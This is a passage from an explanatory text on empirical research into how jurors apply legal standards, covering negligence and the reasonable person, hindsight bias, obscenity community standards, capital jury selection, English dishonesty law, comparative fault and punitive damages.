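Participants in these studies didn't have to judge a person who had hurt someone. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how far conduct must depart from the reasonable amount before people call it unreasonable. Jaeger came closer to a trial by asking people for verdicts.

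In Jaeger's first experiment, 99 Americans each decided four short negligence cases with Delaware's jury instruction in front of them. In one case, Patrick Pendleton had suffered burns in a road accident. Dolman Transportation could have prevented his injuries by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides, but had bought cheaper ones. Jaeger varied the share of those in Dolman's position who would have bought the safer trucks (10 or 90 per cent) and how much more those trucks cost ($25,000 or $75,000). All participants learned that the safer trucks would have been expected to save society $50,000. Under the Hand formula, Dolman was negligent at the lower price but not at the higher one, whatever its competitors would have done.

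Jaeger combined each participant's verdict and their confidence in it into a score from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent). The score averaged 15.3 when 90 per cent of others would have taken the precaution and 10.3 when 10 per cent would have. Social scientists would call this difference, 0.62 standard deviations, medium-sized. The share of negligence verdicts was 77 per cent in the first condition and 49 per cent in the second.

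The price of the precaution made no significant difference. Scores averaged 13.3 when the precaution was worth its cost and 12.2 when it wasn't.

The gap between 10 and 90 per cent may simply have been more striking than the gap between $25,000 and $75,000. So in a second experiment, with 111 people, Jaeger made the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected loss or nine times as much. The cost still had no effect, with almost identical scores (13.5 and 13.7). The effect of what others would do was smaller than before, at 0.37 standard deviations, but still clear.

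Across both experiments, participants found negligence in 66.5 per cent of cases where the precaution was worth its cost and 63.3 per cent of cases where it wasn't. The cases should have suited the Hand formula, since the defendants were companies with time to think and participants had all the numbers needed to apply it.

In the first experiment, 42 per cent of participants found the company negligent even when hardly anyone else would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it saved, which suggests that people don't judge purely by custom. Only 19 of the 99 participants gave verdicts that perfectly matched other people's behaviour, and 5 gave verdicts that perfectly matched the formula. About 6 would have fitted each pattern by chance. Some participants may have thought that a company that injures someone should pay even if it wasn't careless.

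A defender of the economic theory can also object to the jury instruction. As Tobia and colleagues point out, Delaware's text defines negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which encourages jurors to think about what people ordinarily do. The objection is fair when the question is what "reasonable" means, but it matters less for predicting verdicts, because real jurors hear similar instructions.

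In a 1960s experiment about a child who fell into an unattended swimming pool, Edward Green varied the height of the fence and the number of children living nearby. He found that several considerations like those in the Hand formula affected people's judgments. People seem to notice whether a danger is likely and whether a precaution is adequate, but not to multiply the probability of harm by its severity and compare the result with the cost of the precaution. They may even dislike it when a company does so. The economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors often wanted to punish companies for doing an explicit cost-benefit analysis before deciding against a safety measure.

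Law professors tend to agree with lay people. In Eric Martínez and Tobia's survey of more than 600 professors, published in 2023, 84 per cent thought that what is ordinary or customary should inform legal assessments of reasonableness, and 70 per cent said the same of what is good, for example just or fair. Only 40 per cent thought efficiency should.

### The typical person or the most careful

Jaeger distinguishes two ways of judging a defendant by what other people would have done. Under an average standard, a defendant is negligent if most people would have avoided the accident. Under an aspirational standard, the reasonable person is one of the most careful members of the community, so a defendant can be negligent even if only about one person in ten would have avoided it.

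Under the aspirational version, a person can be negligent even if most people would have caused the same accident. This version may also be easier to apply, because jurors can often imagine what a very careful driver would do more easily than they can estimate what most drivers do. Its weakness is that negligence law doesn't require exceptional care. Some American states expressly tell jurors that the reasonable person is not exceptionally careful.

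The aspirational version predicts a jump in negligence verdicts when around 10 per cent of others would have taken the precaution, and the average version predicts one at around 50 per cent. Jaeger gave 60 new participants five cases about companies, in which 0, 10, 25, 50 or 90 per cent of others would have taken the precaution. He found no obvious jump. Scores rose from 10.9 at zero to 11.8, then 12.0, and reached 15.8 at 90 per cent, so participants seem to have treated the behaviour of others as a matter of degree.

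Even when nobody else would have taken the precaution, the score was 10.9, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Participants were about evenly divided over the company that had left it out. Some of them would have supported Judge Hand's ruling on the tugs without radios.

In Jaeger's last experiment, 53 participants judged individuals who had failed to see or hear something, forgotten something, reacted too slowly or made a bad decision. The average score was 6.6 when nobody else would have avoided the accident, and it rose to 13.7 when 90 per cent would have. Eighteen participants gave verdicts that fitted the average standard and four gave verdicts that fitted the aspirational one. In the experiment with companies, five had fitted the average standard and ten the aspirational one.

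People may well demand more of a company considering a purchase than of a driver whose attention slips for a second. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this, and most participants in both fitted neither pattern. But the distinction would make sense, because a company can decide to be among the most careful in its trade, while a person can't decide to have better hearing.

### Guessing from oneself

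Jaeger's participants read the exact percentage of people who would have taken each precaution. Real jurors rarely get such a figure, so they have to estimate it, and the most readily available evidence is what they would have done themselves.

*How to make a reasonable person*, by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, cites a 2020 study by Simpson, Alicke and colleagues, *The reasonably prudent person, or me?*, as evidence that people often judge reasonableness by their own behaviour. On this account, a juror who always reads the label on a bottle of bleach would judge a defendant who didn't more harshly than a juror who never reads labels would.

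This is compatible with Jaeger's results if people believe that others are like them, and there is good evidence that they do. In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board, and then to estimate how other students would respond to the same request. Those who agreed guessed that 62 per cent would agree, while those who refused guessed that 67 per cent would refuse, so at least one group was badly wrong.

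People also believe they would act better than they really would. Hardly any juror who hears about an accident expects that they would have caused it. So projection can make jurors too lenient if they think of what they usually do, or too strict if they think of what they like to believe they would do.

People's circumstances probably also matter. Spruill and Lewis (2023) argue in *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* that people's social surroundings shape what they judge to be reasonable. Someone who has worked night shifts in a supermarket knows how long a spill can go unnoticed when two people are running the whole shop. She is likely to estimate what most shops do better than a lawyer would, though she may also be readier to excuse the staff.

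### Knowing how it ended

Jurors in a negligence trial know from the start that somebody was hurt, which the defendant did not know when deciding what to do. People who know that an event happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 how large the effect of hindsight can be in a negligence case. Their participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Some took part in an imaginary hearing before any flood, and about three quarters of them concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged someone's property, and most of them found the city negligent for reaching that same conclusion. Warning the jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

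Knowing the outcome also affects how lay people judge experts. Susan and Gary LaBine asked mock jurors about therapists who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. The therapist did the same thing in every version of the case. As Tobia and colleagues report, 24 per cent of jurors found the therapist negligent when they learned that the patient had later become violent, compared with 6 per cent when they learned that there had been no violence and 9 per cent when they heard nothing about the outcome.

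People's judgments can also depend on how badly the accident turned out. If a waiter leaves a spill on the floor for half an hour and a customer slips, people tend to hold him more responsible when she breaks her ankle than when she twists it. The philosopher Markus Kneer has found that outcomes even affect whether people call the conduct itself reasonable.

An accident is some evidence of how large the risk was, so a juror who raises their estimate of the risk afterwards can be reasoning correctly. Suppose a person thought, before the fire, that Menlove's hayrick was equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of burning the cottages. A fire is five times as likely if the chance was 5 per cent, so after the fire they should think the higher figure five times as probable as the lower, or 83 per cent likely. But negligence depends on what Menlove should have known beforehand,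 and the fire is not evidence of that.

The psychologists Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman defend outcome-based judgment on different grounds. They argue that punishing people for bad results can teach them to be more careful, even if they meant no harm. That might justify making people pay for the damage they cause, but it doesn't justify calling them careless.

The best evidence that people make a mistake by their own standards when they let luck affect blame comes from Kneer and Edouard Machery. When one group judged a lucky person and another judged an unlucky person who had behaved identically, the second group assigned more blame, largely because they thought the harm had been more probable. When the same people saw both cases side by side, the great majority blamed the two equally. Jurors can't make that comparison because they see only the unlucky person's case.

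Courts have long tried to address the problem through jury instructions. The Delaware instruction that Jaeger used reminds jurors that an accident alone doesn't establish negligence. It probably has little effect, given how little Kamin and Rachlinski's warning achieved.

### Whose reasonable person?

A juror who imagines a reasonable person in the defendant's place has to decide which of the defendant's traits that person shares. Courts take into account blindness and usually childhood, but not an adult's low intelligence. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), however, the Minnesota Supreme Court held a twelve-year-old driving a motorboat to the adult standard.

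The fiercest disputes are about whether the standard should take account of a person's sex. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a sexual harassment case about a man's unwanted love letters to a colleague, a federal appeals court asked how a reasonable woman would have seen the letters. It thought that a standard that ignores sex tends to reflect men's experience. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court used the phrase "reasonable person" in another harassment case, *Harris v. Forklift Systems*. In *State v. Kelly* (1984), about a woman who had killed her violent husband, the New Jersey Supreme Court kept the same standard for men and women but allowed expert evidence about battered women to help jurors judge whether her fear was reasonable.

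Supporters of such adjustments say that the generic reasonable person was never neutral, since the law referred to a "reasonable man" until recently. Critics fear that a "reasonable woman" standard will be based on stereotypes about women, and that people will find it harder to know what the law requires of them. It is also unclear how far the adjustments should go. A standard that took on all of Menlove's characteristics would compare him only with himself, and one adjusted for a defendant's beliefs might excuse a man who shot someone out of racial fear.

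Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which of a defendant's characteristics people keep when nobody gives them a rule. They wrote eleven cases, each with five demographic facts, five dispositions and five actions for the defendant. One defendant was Nadia, a 34-year-old software engineer with red hair who collected vinyl records. Her husband had been in jail for abusing her. One night he came home drunk, said he would kill her some day and began hitting her, and she shot him with his revolver.

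First, 150 people rated how relevant each fact was to the outcome, how much control the defendant had over it and how normal it was. Then 200 others answered one of four questions about the same cases. Some marked the facts that would have been the same for a reasonable person in the defendant's situation, and others marked the facts that would have been different. Participants marked 59 per cent of the facts as the same and only 6 per cent as different, and nearly all the differences were actions. In Nadia's case, the main difference was that she had not sought help after an earlier visit to the emergency room.

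The more normal a fact was, the more likely people were to keep it. Each extra point on the seven-point normality scale multiplied the odds of keeping it by 3.7. People tended to change things that were abnormal and under the defendant's control, and each extra point of control roughly tripled the odds of a change. So they seem to start from the defendant and correct her unusual choices. Many facts appeared on neither the list of things kept nor the list of things changed, and the researchers suggest that people imagine only as much of a person as they need to judge the conduct.

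The last group's ratings bear most directly on the "reasonable woman" standard. These participants saw imaginary jurors who used different standards, such as "a reasonable woman" or a reasonable person with one of the defendant's dispositions, and rated from 0 to 100 whether each standard described the right kind of person to consider. The plain "reasonable person" averaged 68, compared with 55 for standards that included a demographic characteristic and 52 for those that included a disposition. Ratings rose by about 9 points for each extra point of relevance and 5 for each extra point of normality.

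This evidence suggests that people don't object to a "reasonable woman" standard as long as the woman's sex is relevant to the case. Participants thought Nadia's sex was far more relevant to her case than her age, race, hair or job. They would presumably have thought it irrelevant if she had slipped on milk.

The averages of 55 and 52 are misleading because many answers were near the ends of the scale and few were in the middle. Wu and colleagues haven't yet established whether people disagree about the same characteristic or all agree on which characteristics to accept and which to reject. If people disagree and the judge leaves the matter open, some jurors may compare Nadia with a frightened woman and others with nobody in particular, without either group noticing the difference.

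Telling jurors which person to imagine may not change many results, though. Elissa Perry and colleagues studied harassment decisions by American federal trial courts and found only a weak relationship between following a reasonable-woman precedent and deciding for the plaintiff. Judges made those decisions, so they are weak evidence of how juries would respond.

### Does it matter what people call reasonable?

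Many lawyers would object to all these experiments that popular opinion does not determine what the law requires. English judges have long called the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after an ordinary London bus route. In *Healthcare at Home v. Common Services Agency* (2014), Lord Reed, later President of the UK Supreme Court, said that evidence from actual passengers about what they would have done would be "beside the point", because the reasonable man is a legal standard that the court applies. Philosophers make the same objection more generally, following David Hume, who warned against inferring what people ought to do from what they do. Texting while driving, for example, would still be dangerous even if most people did it and most jurors forgave it.

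Jaeger replies that negligence law is a special case because it deliberately leaves the question to lay people, so their understanding of "reasonable" becomes part of the standard. The legal philosopher John Gardner described this as passing the buck. As Tobia and colleagues explain his account, the law uses the word to leave a decision to ordinary reasoning. Like any standard, this gives people less guidance in advance than a rule would, but Tobia and colleagues think the loss is smaller if the word has a shared ordinary meaning, since people can then roughly predict how others will apply it.

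The reply works better in America than in England, where a judge now decides almost every negligence case. Even in America it has limits. The law delegates the question to jurors who have heard the evidence and argued with one another, which people filling in an online form have not done. A judge can also take the question away from the jurors by directing a verdict. And if jurors' views were automatically correct, hindsight bias would be part of the standard of care, and courts would have no reason to warn against it.

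Anyone who relies on jurors to give content to the standard needs a way to separate what they understand by "reasonable" from the errors they make in applying it. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, argues that removing the biases would leave an intermediate standard, a mixture of what people do and what they should do. Kneer and Machery's side-by-side comparison is one way to test what counts as an error. When people see a case with a lucky outcome next to one with an unlucky outcome, most stop treating the two differently, which suggests that they never meant luck to count.

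An economist could say that ignoring the price of a precaution is an error of the same kind, and that jurors would correct it if someone explained the reasoning to them. A little evidence supports this. Before his first experiment, Jaeger tested his cases on a small class of law and economics students at Vanderbilt University, and nearly all applied the Hand formula. But they had chosen to study the subject, and it is hard to tell whether they had thought more carefully about what "reasonable" means or had learned to use the word differently.

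## Juries as the measure of decency, dishonesty and shares of fault

Jurors also decide whether a film is obscene, whether a murderer should be sentenced to death, whether a defendant acted dishonestly, and how much of an accident was the victim's own fault. The law treats each answer partly as the community's. Researchers can test this by asking a sample of the people a jury is supposed to represent the same questions.

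### Obscenity

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects free speech, but since 1957 the Supreme Court has held that it does not protect obscenity. The current test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had sent out a mass mailing of brochures advertising illustrated sex books. An envelope containing five of them reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened it and complained to the police. A jury convicted Miller.

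Chief Justice Burger's opinion set three conditions, all of which a work must meet to be obscene:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, which courts have explained as a shameful, morbid or unhealthy one.
- It shows sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and does so in a patently offensive way.
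- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Burger regarded prurience and offensiveness as essentially questions of fact. He thought the country was too large and diverse for one national answer, and saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate. He accepted that two juries might disagree about the same material. At Miller's trial, the state's expert on Californian standards was a police officer who had conducted a statewide survey and had testified 26 times in the previous year.

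The court soon limited what juries could condemn. A jury in Albany, Georgia, convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a film that many critics had ranked among the ten best of 1971. Georgia argued that the verdict settled the matter. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), Justice Rehnquist replied that jurors do not have "unbridled discretion" over what is patently offensive, because only hard-core sexual material can qualify. The justices watched the film, noted that the camera stayed off the actors' bodies during the sex scenes, and reversed the conviction. Rehnquist added that a conviction over a picture of a woman with a bare midriff could not stand even if a properly instructed jury had been unanimous. This limit works much like a directed verdict in a negligence case.

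Jurors judge literary and artistic value by a different standard. Two attendants at adult bookstores in Rockford, Illinois, had sold magazines to detectives, and the trial judges told the juries to consider how ordinary adults across the state would view the magazines. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong on the question of value. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, which is possible even if only a minority of the population does.

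This reasonable person may have unusual tastes, unlike the one in most negligence instructions. Justice Stevens feared that if most people saw no value in a book, jurors would assume that those people were the more reasonable ones. Justice Scalia joined the decision but thought that artistic value could not be assessed objectively. He suggested that the law would need a "man of tolerably good taste", and said that this phrase showed there was no standard to find. He also doubted that any jury would convict under the statewide standard but acquit under the reasonable-person one.

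### What residents think of the films

In an obscenity trial over a film, prosecutors do not have to prove what the community's standards are. The jurors can watch the film and rely on what they know of their neighbours. Defendants may offer surveys of community standards, but judges often exclude them. *The Empirical Double Standard* (Levine and Chao, 2026) found fewer than thirty published cases that discussed such surveys, and most of the courts rejected them.

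The Massachusetts court, for example, rejected a telephone survey of 200 adults in the Boston area. It doubted that they represented the whole state, and objected that the questions were mainly about whether willing adults should be able to get explicit material. Other courts objected that telephone respondents had not seen the material. An Illinois court was more receptive to a survey of 770 adults, because it feared that jurors without such evidence would apply their own standards instead of the state's.

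In trademark cases, by contrast, judges usually admit imperfect surveys and let the jury decide how much weight to give them. Levine and Chao think judges trust their own moral intuitions in criminal cases but have few intuitions about whether shoppers confuse two brands. Their explanation is plausible, but published appeals are a poor guide to what trial judges usually do, because a defendant whose survey helped win an acquittal had nothing to appeal.

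In *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995), Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues addressed the complaint about telephone surveys by showing people the films. They called random numbers in five counties around Memphis, Tennessee, and offered $30 to adults who accepted that they might have to watch an X-rated film. They randomly assigned the volunteers to watch sexually explicit films at issue in a local prosecution, violent "slasher" films or control material.

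The residents judged that the charged films did not appeal to a shameful or morbid interest in sex and were not patently offensive. They said they would have been much less accepting if the films had included rape and bondage, and almost none would have accepted actors under 18. The results did not show that a majority accepted the slasher films, which no prosecutor had ever charged as obscene, but the residents believed that most other people tolerated them.

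The company on trial paid for the study through its lawyers. A more serious problem is that people who would have hated the films could refuse to take part. The slasher result shows that the volunteers didn't approve of everything they were shown, but it can't show what those who refused would have said.

The same group had earlier studied residents of Charlotte, North Carolina, in a similar way. Far more people thought they should be allowed to see the films themselves than thought the community tolerated them. The researchers attributed this gap to "prosecution-induced intolerance". Charlotte had just had two years of well-publicized obscenity arrests and convictions, and residents may have concluded that their neighbours disapproved. In Tennessee, slasher films were on open display in video shops, so people could have inferred that their neighbours tolerated them.

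If this is right, jurors who honestly report what they think the community tolerates could convict someone over a film that most of the community would accept, and each conviction would make the next more likely. But Linz and colleagues didn't compare Charlotte with a similar county that had no prosecutions, so the gap in Charlotte might have existed anyway. People may just think their neighbours are more prudish than themselves.

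### Jury sentences as evidence of decency

The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Warren wrote that its meaning comes from "evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". Capital jurors decide whether one defendant should die, not what those standards are. The Supreme Court later looks at many such decisions for signs of what the country accepts, but it gives most weight to state legislation.

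In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the death penalty mandatory for first-degree murder. The leading opinion observed that juries had long acquitted guilty people to spare them from execution under such laws. When jurors could choose the sentence, they generally imposed death in under a fifth of capital murder cases. In *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), the court banned the death penalty for the rape of an adult woman, noting that in at least nine out of ten such cases, Georgia juries had not imposed it.

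The Supreme Court has relied on opinion polls only once, according to Levine and Chao. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), which banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, the majority cited more than twenty polls and surveys in a footnote. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that only legislation and jury sentences should count. He trusted juries partly because jurors, unlike poll respondents, are intimately involved in the case.

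But the jurors in capital cases are not a representative sample. Illinois once let prosecutors remove anyone with scruples about the death penalty, and at William Witherspoon's trial they removed nearly half the panel. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a jury chosen in this way could not impose a death sentence. It pointed out that in 1966, 47 per cent of Americans opposed the death penalty and 42 per cent favoured it. Judges could still remove people who would never vote for death, a process lawyers call death qualification, and *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985) extended this to anyone whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their work as a juror.

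To illustrate its effect, suppose that 28 out of 100 residents would choose death in a particular case, and that 30 of the other 72 could never choose it in any case. If the judge removes those 30, supporters of death make up 28 of the remaining 70, or 40 per cent. Defendants can also have jurors removed for being certain to vote for death in every case. If two of the 28 are removed for this reason, the share falls only to 38 per cent, still ten points above the community's.

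Capital juries leave out the strongest opponents of the death penalty, so a death sentence is weak evidence that the community supports it, and a refusal is better evidence that the community does not. This helps the argument in *Coker*, but most death-penalty states require a unanimous jury, so one juror can prevent a death sentence that the other eleven want. Prosecutors also choose the cases in which to seek death, and presumably pick the worst ones. The percentage of juries that impose death therefore doesn't measure the percentage of citizens who support it.

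Death qualification also changes who serves. In 1984, Robert Fitzgerald and Phoebe Ellsworth reported a survey of 811 people eligible for jury service in Alameda County, California. Among those who said they could judge guilt fairly, about 17 per cent would never have voted for death. Death qualification would have excluded about 26 per cent of Black respondents compared with 17 per cent of white respondents, and 21 per cent of women compared with 13 per cent of men.

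The remaining jurors may also be more willing to convict. Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Ellsworth showed 288 people a videotaped murder trial. Before any discussion, 78 per cent of those who could have served on a capital jury voted to convict, compared with 53 per cent of those whom death qualification would have excluded. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court criticized this research but held that death qualification would be constitutional even if the findings were right.

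### Dishonesty in English law

In England, theft and most frauds require dishonesty, and Parliament has left most of that word's meaning to juries. In *R v Feely* (1973), a case about a betting shop manager who had taken about £30 from the shop's safe, the Court of Appeal reasoned that jurors know the standards of ordinary decent people and do not need a judge to define dishonesty for them.

*R v Ghosh* (1982) added a second question to the test for dishonesty. Deb Ghosh, a surgeon, had claimed fees for operations that someone else had performed or that the health service had paid for. The court ruled that jurors must first ask whether the conduct was dishonest by the ordinary standards of reasonable and honest people. If it was, they must also ask whether the defendant realized that those people would consider it dishonest. Lord Lane, who gave the judgment, wanted to protect people such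 as a visitor from a country with free public transport who gets on a London bus without paying.

The second question gave defendants something close to the defence Menlove had wanted after his hayrick burned down. A person with a badly distorted idea of honesty might not realize that others would condemn his conduct, so he had a better chance of acquittal than someone with ordinary standards of honesty.

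The UK Supreme Court rejected it in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, had won about £7.7 million at a London casino by exploiting tiny differences in the pattern on the backs of the cards. He and a companion had persuaded the croupier to turn certain cards round by pretending to be superstitious. The casino refused to pay, and he sued. The trial judge believed that Ivey didn't regard this as cheating, but Ivey still lost.

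Under *Ivey*, jurors first establish what the defendant knew or believed about the facts. They then judge what he did by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not he recognized those standards. Lord Lane's visitor would still not be dishonest, because he believed that the bus was free. *Ivey* was a civil case without a jury, and its outcome did not depend on its remarks about criminal law, but the Court of Appeal adopted them for criminal trials in *R v Barton and Booth* (2020).

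Both versions assume that ordinary decent people share a standard. The legal scholar Edward Griew called this a fiction in 1985 and predicted that juries would reach inconsistent verdicts. Emily Finch and Stefan Fafinski later tested the assumption in a large online study at Brunel University. They asked members of the public about everyday situations and found considerable disagreement over what was dishonest.

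Even moderate disagreement about what counts as dishonest could easily lead to different results for similar defendants. Suppose 70 per cent of the public think some conduct is dishonest. The chance that twelve randomly chosen jurors all think so at the start is 0.7¹², or about 1.4 per cent. Roughly a quarter of juries would start with at least ten who think so, the minimum for a majority verdict in England. The other juries would have to change some minds to reach a verdict.

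The Law Commission, which advises on the reform of English law, however, concluded in 2002 that inconsistent verdicts were only a theoretical risk and that the *Ghosh* test worked in practice. In many trials, the dispute is over whether the defendant lied or took the money, and hardly anyone would call a proven lie for profit honest. Finch and Fafinski's results matter most when the facts are agreed and the defendant says they did nothing wrong. Nobody knows how often real juries disagree about whether such conduct was dishonest, since English law makes it a crime to ask jurors about their deliberations.

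### Dividing fault in percentages

Nathan Goodman's widow lost her case in 1927 because her husband had been careless at the railway crossing. Nearly all American states have since replaced that all-or-nothing rule with comparative fault, under which jurors divide responsibility between the parties in percentages. The judge then reduces the award by the injured person's share.

Suppose the shopper who slipped on the milk was reading her phone at the time. The jurors put her loss at $100,000 and assign 80 per cent of the fault to the shop and 20 per cent to her, so she receives $80,000. What happens at higher percentages depends on the state:

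| Shopper's share of the fault | Award if no share bars her claim | Award if a share of 50% or more bars it | Award if only a share above 50% bars it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

A small change in the jury's estimate of the plaintiff's share of fault can therefore leave her with no damages. States disagree about whether to tell jurors about the cut-off. Jurors who know where it is may adjust the percentages to reach the award they want, while those who don't may bar a claim by accident.

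Jurors get little help in dividing fault, though judges can overturn a division that no reasonable jury could have made. The *Restatement* recommends considering how risky each person's conduct was, how aware they were of the danger and how strongly their conduct contributed to the harm. It gives no method for combining these factors, which can conflict. For example, a shopper who glanced at her phone may have contributed a great deal to her own fall, though hardly anyone would condemn what she did.

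English judges, who divide fault without a jury, have partly solved this with fixed figures. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal said damages should be reduced by 25 per cent if wearing a seat belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, and by 15 per cent if it would have made them considerably less severe. Holmes wanted judges to set rules like these for situations that recur.

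Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, report that jurors are often suspicious of people who sue and willing to blame them for their own injuries. Jurors also expect more of companies than of individuals. In an experiment by Robert MacCoun, mock jurors made larger awards against a corporation than against a wealthy individual with identical assets, while the defendant's wealth made no difference to compensation. So if someone slipped on spilled milk, jurors would probably assign a larger share of the blame to a supermarket than to a rich neighbour.

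Other researchers found a similar pattern when they put accident cases into public opinion surveys in the United States and Japan. People in both countries thought a corporate employer was better able to foresee and avoid a negligent injury than an individual employer. This is fairly good evidence that the public shares the view of jurors who hold companies to a higher standard.

Jurors are less reliable when they have to turn their views into numbers. In 1999, Darlene Zickafoose and Brian Bornstein found that mock jurors reduced damages for an injured person's carelessness even before the percentage reduction for fault. In the shopper's case, jurors might cut her $100,000 to $80,000 because she was partly to blame, and the judge would then take off another 20 per cent, leaving her with $64,000. Diamond and Salerno point out that jurors may learn only at the end of a trial that they can divide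 fault. Until then, they may listen to the evidence as if one side had to be wholly responsible.

Setting the total sum also involves value judgments. Hans, in *What's It Worth?*, argues that even an award for whiplash expresses a community's judgment, since the instructions leave the jury to decide what compensation is "fair and reasonable". Solomon thinks this rarely matters, because apart from rare punitive awards, only pain and suffering has no clear price. In one survey, people eligible for jury service in Illinois valued pain and suffering more highly than the state's judges did, but in New York the two groups gave similar amounts.

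### Which community?

When jurors speak for the community, somebody has to define that community. *Jenkins* allows a judge to tell jurors to apply "community standards" without saying which community. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, courts have accepted communities ranging from all of Texas to a three-county area. A film could be acceptable to most Texans but offensive to most people in the county where the trial takes place.

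Prosecutors can take advantage of these local differences by choosing where to bring a case. In one case, federal agents in Pittsburgh bought films online from a company in Los Angeles, which allowed the government to prosecute it in western Pennsylvania. A seller who wants to be safe everywhere has to follow the strictest town's standards. Justice Brennan raised this problem in 1964, and Burger answered in *Miller* that a national standard would suppress material in places where people accepted it. His answer was stronger when a seller could choose where to send the brochures. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), a federal appeals court in California adopted a national standard for obscene email, but another appeals court declined to follow it the next year.

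The other standards have a similar problem. The Eighth Amendment applies a national standard of decency, but the evidence for it comes from state laws and from local juries that exclude the strongest opponents of the death penalty. English law judges dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people in general. Tom Hayes, a trader convicted of rigging a benchmark interest rate, argued that the practices of his trade should count, but in 2015 the Court of Appeal held that no market sets its own standard of honesty. (The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2025 because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from deciding whether the submitted rates were genuine.) In accident cases, the jurors usually come from near the court, and nobody tells them whose habits to compare with the shopper's.

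Drawing a boundary may not be enough to establish a community standard. In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Alan Miller uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual opinions into a group decision, to argue that no community standard can meet all the conditions he thinks it should.

One can escape his conclusion by rejecting one of the conditions, but a simpler example shows how such problems arise. Suppose a third of a town thinks a film is both prurient and patently offensive, a third thinks it is only prurient, and a third thinks it is only offensive. Two thirds of the town would call it prurient and two thirds would call it offensive, so the film seems to meet both requirements. Yet only a third of the town thinks it meets both. A survey that asks about each requirement separately would hurt the seller's case, while one that asks about both together would help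 it. Requiring all twelve jurors to agree on the verdict avoids the contradiction, but their agreement doesn't settle which survey describes the town.

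## How much jurors disagree, and how the form of the question changes it

The form of a question affects how much jurors agree on the answer. Jurors find a defendant negligent or not, and they divide fault on a scale that stops at 100 per cent. But when American jurors award punitive damages, a sum added to compensation in order to punish the defendant and deter others, they have to name an amount of money, usually without being told what a small or a large amount would be.

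The results can look arbitrary. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor sued BMW because it had repainted his new car before selling it and hadn't told him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. Another Alabama jury heard much the same complaint against BMW and awarded no punitive damages. The state's highest court cut Gore's punitive award to $2 million, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was still "grossly excessive".

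### Outrage, punishment and dollars

The two juries may have judged BMW's conduct differently, or they may have attached different sums to similar judgments. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade tried to separate these possibilities in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997; published in the Yale Law Journal in 1998). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. Participants had to assume the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation.

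One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how much punishment it deserved, also from 0 to 6, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers varied the company's size and, in some cases, the severity of the injury, making 28 versions in all.

People from different backgrounds put the cases in nearly the same order. The researchers averaged each demographic group's punishment ratings for every version and correlated the averages. A correlation of 1 means that two groups' averages rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated. The correlation was just over 0.97 between men and women and between Black and white participants, and 0.99 between the lowest and highest income groups.

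Averages don't show how much people within each group disagree, though, and a jury has at most twelve members. To find out how much one jury would differ from the next, the researchers formed synthetic juries by pooling the answers of people who never met. For each of the 28 case versions, they drew twelve answers at random from those given on one scale and treated the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with new juries until they had 60 sets of 28 verdicts for each scale, then correlated every pair of sets.

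The typical correlation between sets was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. These are the results for five of the versions, which the researchers named after the injured customer:

| Case | Average punishment rating | Median award | Range covering 95% of juries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joan (large company, severe injury) | 5.14 | $2,000,000 | $500,000 to $15,000,000 |
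| Martin (medium company, severe injury) | 4.98 | $1,000,000 | $350,000 to $4,000,000 |
| Susan (large company) | 3.27 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Carl (medium company) | 2.78 | $155,000 | $15,000 to $375,000 |
| Sarah (large company) | 0.51 | $0 | $0 to $1,000 |

Juries from the same county could have ordered the company in Joan's case to pay half a million dollars or fifteen million. In Sarah's case the juries agreed closely, probably because zero dollars means the same thing to everybody.

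The correlations for the ratings were high partly because some of the companies had done almost nothing wrong and others had behaved terribly, which made it easy to agree on much of the order. Twelve of the 28 versions had average punishment ratings between 4.7 and 5.2, and juries probably agreed much less about the order of those. But the juries that set dollar amounts judged the same cases, so the choice of cases doesn't explain why they agreed so much less.

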